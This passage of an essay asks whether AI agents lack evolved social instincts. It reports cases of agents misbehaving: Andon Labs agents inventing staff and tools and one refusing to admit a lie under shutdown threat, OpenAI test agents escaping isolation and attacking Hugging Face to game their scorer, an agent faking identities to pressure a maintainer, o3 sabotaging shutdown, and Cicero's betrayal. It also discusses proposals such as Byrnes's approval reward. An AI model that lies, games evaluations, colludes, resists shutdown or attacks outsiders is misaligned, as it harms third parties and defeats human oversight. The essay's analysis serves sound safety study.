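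Claudius also made poor business decisions when customers weren't pressuring it. When one person offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sell for $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

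An employee questioned why Claudius offered a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and later announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too quick to grant requests, which would be a case of over-weighting one value. But memory was also a serious problem, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Claudius may have resumed the discounts simply because it had lost track of its decision.

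Models from other companies behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, six language models and more than 500 customers. Total sales exceeded $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit. In one promotion, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent didn't calculate the cost of the promotion until someone asked whether it was viable. It then found that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against $40 in revenue, and eventually cancelled the orders.

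The agents also lied, almost always by inventing something that would satisfy a customer. Eagerness to please can evidently lead to false statements as well as bad bargains. One agent based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made up a pricing team of four named people when someone asked who made sure prices were fair. Another, based on GPT-5, claimed to have a purchasing tool that didn't exist and wouldn't admit the lie when Andon Labs threatened to shut it down.

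No human shopkeeper faced the same treatment as the agents. Andon Labs' customers, many of them at AI companies, tried to trick the agents several times a day. Few people would do that to a human shop assistant for weeks, because the assistant would get angry, remember them and complain to a manager. A person might have given away less partly because customers would have asked for less. Even so, a human shop assistant would be very unlikely to sell a car for a dollar.

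### The blue blazer

Claudius's problems went beyond pricing. On 31 March 2025, it referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

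When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place, and it used this meeting to explain the episode as a joke. After that it stopped claiming to be a person.

Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the confusion. The set-up may have contributed, since it was partly deceptive and presented Slack to Claudius as email. Claudius may instead have slipped out of the assistant character, as the models did in Lu and colleagues' long conversations. Nearly every shopkeeper in human text has a body, so weeks of writing like a shopkeeper may have made Claudius more likely to continue as a human one. This is only a guess about a single episode. But we would expect this kind of failure if the fragility version of the argument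 were right, and healthy people under pressure at work don't fail this way.

### What better models and tools fixed

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what each item had cost, keep records of customers, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

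The researchers also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. In one message, Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and set a quarterly target of $15,000, of which the business had earned $2,649.20. It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

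Most of the remaining errors happened because the agents weren't suspicious enough. Claudius announced that a member of staff had become chief executive without checking the claim. When someone reported shoplifting, it offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius and Cash were also ready to agree a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. That mistake is weaker evidence about social competence, because most people haven't heard of the law either.

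Better information and compulsory checks therefore fixed many of the commercial errors, much as banks and courts protect people whose judgement has failed. The agent was still credulous, but training might fix that, since the researchers hadn't trained the model for shopkeeping or added new defences against manipulation. Part of the improvement also came from Anthropic's employees growing tired of asking for discounts.

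### Tougher customers

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions. The technology columnist Joanna Stern describes the result in an article that To Vima republished. With a handful of customers, the first version kept to its rules. After nearly 70 journalists had joined, it bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away, and its losses passed $1,000. The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash in charge, resisted for a while, but both versions eventually gave in to persistent persuasion and charged nothing.

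Anthropic and Andon Labs thought Claudius might have failed because many instructions and conversations had filled its context window, which holds the limited amount of text a model can use at once. If they are right, overload was part of the cause. A human shopkeeper also gets confused when seventy people argue with him, but he can close the shop for the night and ask a colleague what he has agreed to.

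Later agents seem harder to exploit. Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for a business conference in June 2026, and about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break it beforehand. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana, including one that an editor falsely presented as official. But it did much worse with dozens of simultaneous requests. It lost track of orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything the night before the conference.

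Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he doubted humans could do much better than the agent now running Anthropic's vending machine. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the article includes no accounts to support it. His company has moved on to larger businesses. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes a shop whose agent, Luna, had a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. Luna hired staff but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders.

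Simulations allow fairer comparisons between models, because every model faces the same events. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which agents run a vending business for a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, and Epoch AI notes that even the top models earn only a small fraction of this. Most people might also earn far less than that. One person tried the original version of the test in 2025 and finished with less money than the best models averaged. But those models also had runs in which they forgot orders and never recovered. The fragility version predicts this pattern of a good average with occasional collapses, though one human attempt can't show whether people avoid such collapses.

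### A market of agents

In a shop, only one side of the bargain is an AI system. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, put agents on both sides. Their simulated market at Microsoft had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, asked their agents questions, compared offers and paid. The researchers scored each purchase with the formula

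U = V × F − P

where V is what the customer would gain from a suitable purchase, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. V was twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants tacos and outdoor seating, and the tacos cost $10 on average, so that V is $20. Buying them for $9 at a restaurant with outdoor seating scores 20 − 9 = 11. Buying them for $7 at a restaurant without it scores −7.

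The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with smaller open models. When the market showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. All the models did worse with an ordinary search. When the list of results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

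Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents. Stronger models, especially Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly resisted, while GPT-4o and two small open models often paid the manipulators. This fits the explanation that gullible models are immature. But Sonnet 4.5 also gave away the journalists' snacks. In the simulated market, it had to see through a fixed description during one purchase, whereas the journalists had days to see what failed and try something else. A model can therefore resist manipulation in a short test and still fail when people keep looking for a weakness.

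Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers most evenly, chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third's 13.3%. By Bansal and colleagues' calculation, answering first gave a business an advantage of 10 to 30 times, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food.

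The agents had instructions to find the lowest price among suitable businesses, and asking for another offer took only a message, yet they tended to take the first acceptable offer. People often do this too, and it is sensible when waiting has a serious downside. The bias appeared in models from different companies as well as in copies of the same one, which is good evidence for the prediction about shared failure. Nobody tested people in the same market, so the bias isn't good evidence about ancestry. The researchers also suspect that their market's design caused some of the trouble with long lists.

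### When nobody is trying to cheat

Agents did better in a friendlier market. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them without supervision. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, after which people exchanged the actual goods. Employees rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent guessed its owner's taste accurately but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

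The researchers ran three more versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. But employees rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the deals Haiku made for them.

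Haiku's disadvantage doesn't need an evolutionary explanation, because neither model has a longer history in groups than the other. The people who did worse didn't notice, which should worry customers. If a friend had sold the bike for $38, the bike's owner might have heard about the higher offer from someone else, but a person whose agent bargains out of sight has nothing to compare the price with.

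### Why copies fail together

People consult several advisers because one is likely to catch another's mistake. Suppose the woman with the café asks five people, each of whom is wrong about 10% of such questions, and follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that three or more are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

which is less than 1%. If she asks five copies of a model that share every error, the chance is still 10%. If the copies act as one on half the questions and err independently on the rest, it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.0086, or about 5.4%.

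Copies of a model don't always give the same answer, because models choose words partly at random and each copy may have seen different messages. But a bias in the parameters affects all of them. Anthropic gives this explanation for the failures of Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. The two agents also led each other off topic. Employees sometimes arrived in the morning to find that they had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A human manager would probably have ended the conversation or asked how it was relevant to the business.

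Models from different companies make similar mistakes too. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend that year, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. If the trend continues, using one model to check another will give a company less protection as both models improve.

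Those studies mostly use questions with known answers, so they don't show that models share social errors to the same degree. The bias towards first offers suggests that models share at least some. People share errors too (a good optical illusion works on nearly everyone), but they differ more in whom they trust and what they refuse to do.

Influence between agents can reduce their independence further. In 2025, Zhiyuan Weng and colleagues let models see other agents' answers before giving their own. The models tended to follow a wrong majority, as many of Asch's participants did, and the size of the majority and the length of the earlier interaction both affected this. In another 2025 experiment, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same name for something. Whole groups settled on a shared name without central direction. The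 researchers also found two effects that testing one agent at a time would have missed. Some groups developed a strong preference that their members hadn't shown individually, and a committed minority could overturn an established choice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt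 works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. They asked for help, shared ideas and formed teams with others that had the same task. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originally came from this coordinator. The agents also developed signals for claiming a job, vetoing a plan and telling others to stop. They sometimes came into conflict, but they still coordinated far better than the 2023 version of GPT-4 did when it had to take turns in a simple game.

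Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little time or budget left and pressing them hard to volunteer. These were good targets because an agent with almost no chance of success gives up very little by helping, so even a low welfare trade-off ratio, meaning a small weight on the others' success, is enough to make helping worthwhile.

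This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems cannot handle social life. The agents understood what their partners needed, divided the work and made sacrifices for one another, but they gave much less weight to the company they were attacking. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

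Human groups can also be loyal to their members and ruthless to outsiders, so we don't need the agents' lack of an evolutionary history to explain that combination. The lack of dissent is more unusual, since about a quarter of Asch's participants never went along with the majority. But the agents ran on a small number of models, so their decisions to join were far from independent.

### Poor skill or missing restraint?

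In both Project Vend and the attack on Hugging Face, the agents favoured those who were sending them messages, although the two cases suggest opposite weaknesses. Claudius gave too much to whoever was talking to it, while the agents in July gave too little consideration to a company that wasn't in the conversation. An agent needs some resistance to the influence of those messaging it, whether it runs a shop or belongs to a group that is planning something wrong.

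Task incentives explain much of the July attack without reference to evolutionary history. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and an automated scorer would decide whether they had passed. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents that looked for a way to cheat and found the message board were usually ones with impossible tasks. The 90% figure therefore comes from agents that were mostly already trying to cheat, and it is weak evidence of how many of the tens of thousands would have joined if invited.

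People also cheat when they face impossible targets. In 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo revealed that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years for practices such as opening accounts customers hadn't asked for. The employees had been under intense pressure to meet sales quotas. Most of their colleagues kept their jobs, and some reported the practice to the bank or to journalists. Better targets would have prevented much of the fraud, but the employees who refused to take part must have had some other reason. Incentives can likewise explain why the agents were tempted, but not why so few of those on the message board refused after recognising that the attack was wrong.

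The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days while the company's own inquiry was still under way, and used automated classification for some of their estimates. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what produced its behaviour. Errors in the exact counts wouldn't change the general account of the attack, but the claim that agents wanted to help their peers relies heavily on taking their reasoning at face value.

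In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, described a second case from that summer, in which an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. Pretending to be several people works only if the target treats their agreement as independent, so the tactic exploits something the agent has learned about human judgement. If an agent is rewarded for a result that someone else controls, pressuring that person is one way to get the reward. This looks like social skill without restraint, although one case can't show how often agents would do the same.

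Humans had already used the tactic. In 2022, several accounts that were probably fake complained to the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used free program, that he was working too slowly. He gave more responsibility to a helpful contributor, who inserted a backdoor into the software two years later. Whoever was behind this had the evolutionary history that AI systems lack. But they spent more than two years winning one man's trust, while copies of an agent could attempt the same thing with many maintainers at once.

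## Could social instincts be built into AI systems?

Agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. If natural selection gave people a stronger reason to refuse, developers could try to give AI systems something similar. Researchers have suggested rewarding machines for other people's approval, giving them bodily needs, and training them in populations where their partners keep changing. If one of these methods worked, the missing-evolution argument would be right that AI systems lack something people have, but engineers could supply it.

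### A reward for approval

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that AI researchers have largely mastered how to structure a network and make it learn from errors, but have paid much less attention to what should count as an error. The brain probably has many specific training signals that evolved for particular purposes, whereas language models learn mostly from a few broad ones.

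The most detailed proposal for a social signal is Approval Reward, from Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute. He explains its importance for AI in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). Approval Reward fires most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. It feels good if the other person seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased. The reward also fires when we only imagine what an absent person would think. Byrnes guesses that this happens thousands of times a day in most people.

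It isn't obvious how genes could produce such a reward, because they can't label in advance the thoughts a person will have. Nobody is born with a brain cell for "my sister thinks my café plan is brave". Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he first posted in 2024. Innate detectors respond to faces and voices and switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about a person". Learning extends this signal to people who aren't there. While it is on, attention to one's own bodily feelings drops for a fraction of a second, so any feeling that comes to mind belongs to the other person. In simplified form, the reward is then

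r = f × a × p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, a is how important the encounter feels, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The circuit responds strongly when someone turns to face us or catches our eye, and at that moment she is usually thinking about us. People therefore learn to want to be liked as well as to want their friends to be happy.

Suppose the man in the café sees the woman as a friend (f = 1), the conversation matters to him (a = 0.8), and she looks hurt by his criticism (p = −0.5). The reward is −0.4, which by itself would push him to flatter her. But he can imagine how her sister will look at him next year if he says nothing, and that thought also carries a penalty.

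The circuit is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says he is less confident about it than about the general background. In a comment on *Social drives 2*, he says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet found the proposed "friend" and "enemy" cells. The 2026 version of his paper is still subtitled "a sketch". There is better evidence for the behaviour he wants to explain. Estrada, writing for the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that Sznycer, Cosmides and their colleagues regard pride as an internal reward that draws people towards acts others value. This fits Approval Reward, but would also fit other mechanisms. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) think people have a separate motive to match others' expectations, which doesn't aim at approval or any other reward.

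### Why people behave when nobody is watching

Byrnes contrasts Approval Reward with the usual way of training a machine. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following them, rather than to value the rules themselves, because it was never rewarded for unnoticed obedience. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* similarly argues that a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught, since the programme that assigns the penalty can't respond to a lie it doesn't detect.

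Suppose that an adviser gains 3 points by lying about the café and loses 10 if the lie is discovered. If the chance of discovery is q, the adviser gains on average by lying whenever 3 > 10q, or whenever q is below 0.3. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but never to zero. Now suppose that imagining the woman's reaction takes away another 4 points, whether or not the lie is discovered. Lying is then worthwhile only if 3 > 4 + 10q, which is not true for any value of q.

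A person would still lie if the temptation were bigger. Byrnes's rough guess is that about 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms. Even if he is right, mild inconvenience often outweighs that motive, since most of the staff in Cohn's wallet experiment didn't contact the owner of a wallet with no money in it.

His argument about the robot is strongest for a machine that keeps learning, because a general liking for rules would fade as it went unrewarded. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so if training produced a general habit of honesty, later experience of safe lies would not weaken it.

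### Three kinds of future AI

Byrnes thinks that whether future systems will have anything like Approval Reward depends on how people build them. Language models learn so much by imitating people that they already show some of the behaviour Approval Reward produces. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable, and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes writes "Beats me" about who is right, and stays out of the debate because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything a capable person can.

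Byrnes is much more confident about agents that learn mainly by reinforcement learning. These would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, and nobody knows how to do that yet. An AI system also wouldn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society, so even a faithful copy of the circuit might lead it to learn something else. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that someone who has worked out how the brain produces intelligence asks him which reward function to write, a question he is still trying to answer.

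The remaining case is the ideal utility maximiser, a theoretical agent that always chooses whatever best serves its goal. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward can't have the effects it has in humans within this framework. Such an agent values its desires only for what they help it achieve. People also want to have desires their friends would admire, which is why someone can crave sweets and wish he didn't.

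Current models are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so they fall between the two cases. Task rewards do not seem to always erase what models have learned from people, since the version of Claude trained to reason stayed cooperative in Li and Shirado's games.

### Has anyone tried it?

No one has built Approval Reward, but researchers have tested simpler social rewards. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind gave learning agents a dislike of inequality, similar to the κ that Qi and colleagues used to describe people's choices. In one of their games, apples stop growing unless some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. Ordinary agents kept looking for apples and left the river dirty, but agents that lost points for being better off than the others learned to clean it.

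That is encouraging, but the programme could read every agent's score directly. An AI adviser has to infer how people feel, so it could raise its reward by deceiving them or by persuading itself that they are pleased. It could also change whose approval it seeks. One reader of Byrnes's post said he replaced the imagined judge in his mind with a fictional character and then felt proud of doing selfish things. This is a single anonymous account, but an AI system might make such a change more easily than a person. It might also not value human approval at all, much as people don't care what pigeons think of them.

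Byrnes also has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work in artificial general intelligence, though he has no proof that it can't. One problem is that the reward also makes an agent want to impress real people in the future, which gives it a reason to resist anyone who tries to change it.

### Giving a machine something to lose

An approval signal makes other people's reactions matter to a machine, but Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that the machine's own condition should matter to it first. They wanted engineers to design robots around homeostasis, the process that keeps a living body's temperature, energy and other conditions within safe limits. A robot with soft, sensor-filled skin could detect when the skin tears, which would give the robot its own reason to prefer some outcomes to others.

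Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied this to empathy in 2023. They argued that most work on artificial empathy encourages sociopathic behaviour because it teaches machines to recognise and display feelings but ignores feeling itself. A vulnerable machine could use its own states to understand someone else's distress and treat that distress as partly its own.

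Simulations have tested parts of the idea. In 2022, Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven built a network whose learning rate could rise or fall depending on the pictures it classified, so its mistakes could impair its ability to learn. When they kept changing which labels went with which pictures, the vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was largest when the labels changed fastest. This is a kind of robustness, but the experiment didn't involve social interaction.

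In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and Man gave each agent a partner. The agents had to keep their own internal state healthy in three simple environments. Some could observe how their partner was doing. Others had their state coupled to their partner's, so that the partner's distress affected their own well-being. Only the coupled agents learned to help their partners.

Suppose an agent is 2 units short of food, its partner is 6 units short, and half the partner's shortage counts as the agent's own. The agent's total shortage is 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. Eating a unit reduces this total by 1, while giving a unit away reduces it by 0.5, so the agent eats until it is full and then shares. In this simplified version, the coupling has the same effect as a welfare trade-off ratio of 0.5.

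The result weakens the claim that vulnerability leads to empathy. All the agents were vulnerable, but those that only had information about their partner's need didn't help. The help came from the coupling, which the researchers had built in. Vulnerability doesn't guarantee empathy in people either, since prisoners with high psychopathy scores respond normally to the thought of their own injury. If the coupling is what matters, a designer might get similar behaviour by rewarding an agent for others' welfare without giving it any needs of its own.

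Even an agent that suffers when others suffer may not help them. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that someone who suffers at the sight of suffering can feel better by looking away. A machine could likewise stop attending to the person in distress. Sympathy also makes whoever feels it easier to manipulate. Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, already gave discounts to anyone who pleaded, and a customer's pretended misery would have been even more effective if Claudius had found it painful.

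Self-preservation is a more serious worry. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system with almost any goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. A machine with bodily needs would also want to survive for its own sake. Man and Damasio suggest tying its feelings to those of others, so that it can't do well by hurting them. But in an emergency its interests could still conflict with theirs, and a machine that gave their feelings half the weight of its own (a coupling of 0.5) would favour itself.

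Designers could reduce the danger by choosing needs that the machine can fully satisfy, such as a charged battery, and by ensuring that being switched off doesn't count as harm. Such a machine would have less to lose, which weakens the reason for making it vulnerable. If it could suffer, building it would also raise a moral problem. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial suffering.

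### Training among changing partners

Engineers who don't know which social instincts to program could instead recreate some of the conditions that produced them. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how living among others keeps giving animals new problems to solve. When food runs short, competition favours individuals that find a new source. Predators and prey keep forcing each other to improve, as do cheats and the partners who try to detect them.

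Training can use the same effect. A beginner chess program that learned from wins would learn nothing by playing only grandmasters, because it would never win. Against a copy of itself, it would win about half its games, and the copy would improve as it did. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against several pools of opponents that forced it to learn particular strategies. This kept it robust against varied styles of play.

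Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are mainly interested in how such pressures could produce new ideas, and they don't claim that the results would be kind. They acknowledge that existing methods for training cooperative groups "tend to be brittle and generalise poorly to novel situations". Mammals form bonds with the help of inherited brain chemistry, which first served the relationship between mother and young, and later friendships and alliances. Agents without such a starting point may have to discover cooperation by luck.

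Jane Wang, one of the paper's authors, had already tried to evolve a starting point in 2019. She and her colleagues let agents learn during their lives while selection slowly changed the internal rewards they learned from. Groups cooperated when their members shared an evolved reward and selection favoured rewards that raised the whole group's score. Selecting agents by their individual scores with random partners worked much less well. Selection can produce something like a social instinct in a simple game, but only if researchers select for the right thing.

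### Meeting strangers

If lacking an evolutionary history makes AI systems socially fragile, agents should do well with familiar partners and badly with strangers. Micah Carroll and colleagues found this pattern in 2019 using a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves worked well together but much less well with people, who didn't follow the routines the copies had developed.

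Training with a wider range of partners helped. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to play Overcooked alongside many others, including earlier versions that still played badly. The agent learned to work around a partner's mistakes. It scored higher with unfamiliar people than agents that had trained with copies of themselves, and the people preferred working with it. This is good evidence that at least some social fragility comes from training with too narrow a range of partners. But players in Overcooked share a single score, so none of them can gain by cheating.

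Two recent contests used games in which players' interests conflict. The 2023 Melting Pot contest attracted more than 100 teams, who trained groups of agents to cooperate with one another and with agents they had not met in training. Several entries beat the organisers' baselines. The 2024 Concordia contest tested language-model agents in situations such as haggling and organising a strike. Its organisers found that the agents fell far short of what reliable cooperation would require, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

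The Concordia agents got most of their social knowledge from text, so their failures aren't evidence against training agents in populations. The failures suggest that text alone was not enough. However, the contests ranked AI agents against other AI agents, and people also find it hard to persuade strangers to join a strike.

### Would a tribe produce a friend?

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of raising AI agents in artificial tribes. They think that if evolution started again from around the jellyfish, it would almost certainly not produce the same minds. Even a restart from primates might not reproduce human kindness, because biologists have probably overlooked at least one of its vital causes. Gradient descent would make the outcome even less predictable. Agents in a tribe need some way to get along, but friendship is only one solution,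 and they warn that people wouldn't be happy with most of the others. For example, a tribe might settle on constant surveillance, and its members would then behave well only when watched.

Their argument is convincing against anyone who expects to get human minds this way, but less so against the more modest hope of getting agents that cooperate reliably. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that reciprocity and alliances tend to appear in animals that live in lasting groups of unrelated individuals, so similar social conditions seem to produce some similar behaviour. But the animals being compared also share much of their brain chemistry, which AI systems lack.

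Developers can also test a trained population and discard the results they don't like, which nobody could do with human ancestors. But a test can't easily distinguish an agent that cares about its partners from one that has learned to recognize when it is being tested.

### Leaving out the worst instincts

Evolution gave people deceit, status-seeking and hostility to outsiders along with friendship, and a competitive training environment can reward the same traits. In 2022, Meta reported that its AI system Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and secret moves, at the level of strong human players. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, but in 2024 Peter Park and colleagues described a game in which Cicero promised to support England while planning with Germany to attack England. Diplomacy rewards well-timed betrayal, so an agent that learns to win will tend to learn betrayal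 too.

A designer who writes the rewards by hand seems to have more control, but Byrnes's proposed circuit produces harmful motives as readily as kind ones. In *Social drives 1*, he divides its output into four rewards:

| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person isn't thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| You see a friend | Approval: you want her to like you | Sympathy: you want her to be happy |
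| You see an enemy | Provocation: you want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude: you want her to suffer |

Sympathy also fails when people don't see someone as a person, which is how Byrnes explains dehumanisation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed similarly little concern for the company.

The obvious fix is to keep f above zero so that the machine never sees anyone as an enemy, but this might also remove its willingness to stand up to people who break the rules. A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that Approval Reward can't explain how punishment began, because punishing a cheat wins approval only where people already see punishment as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that it could begin with ordinary quarrels. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each is making the other's evening worse, and they start to treat each other as enemies. Onlookers learn that people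 get angry about what they dislike, so anger at a liar can then show that someone values honesty.

If he is right, hostility is part of what makes people enforce norms, which fits the recalibrational theory of anger. A shopkeeping agent with sympathy but no hostility would need something else to make it refuse a customer who keeps asking for a discount, such as a fixed minimum price or a manager who has to approve the sale.
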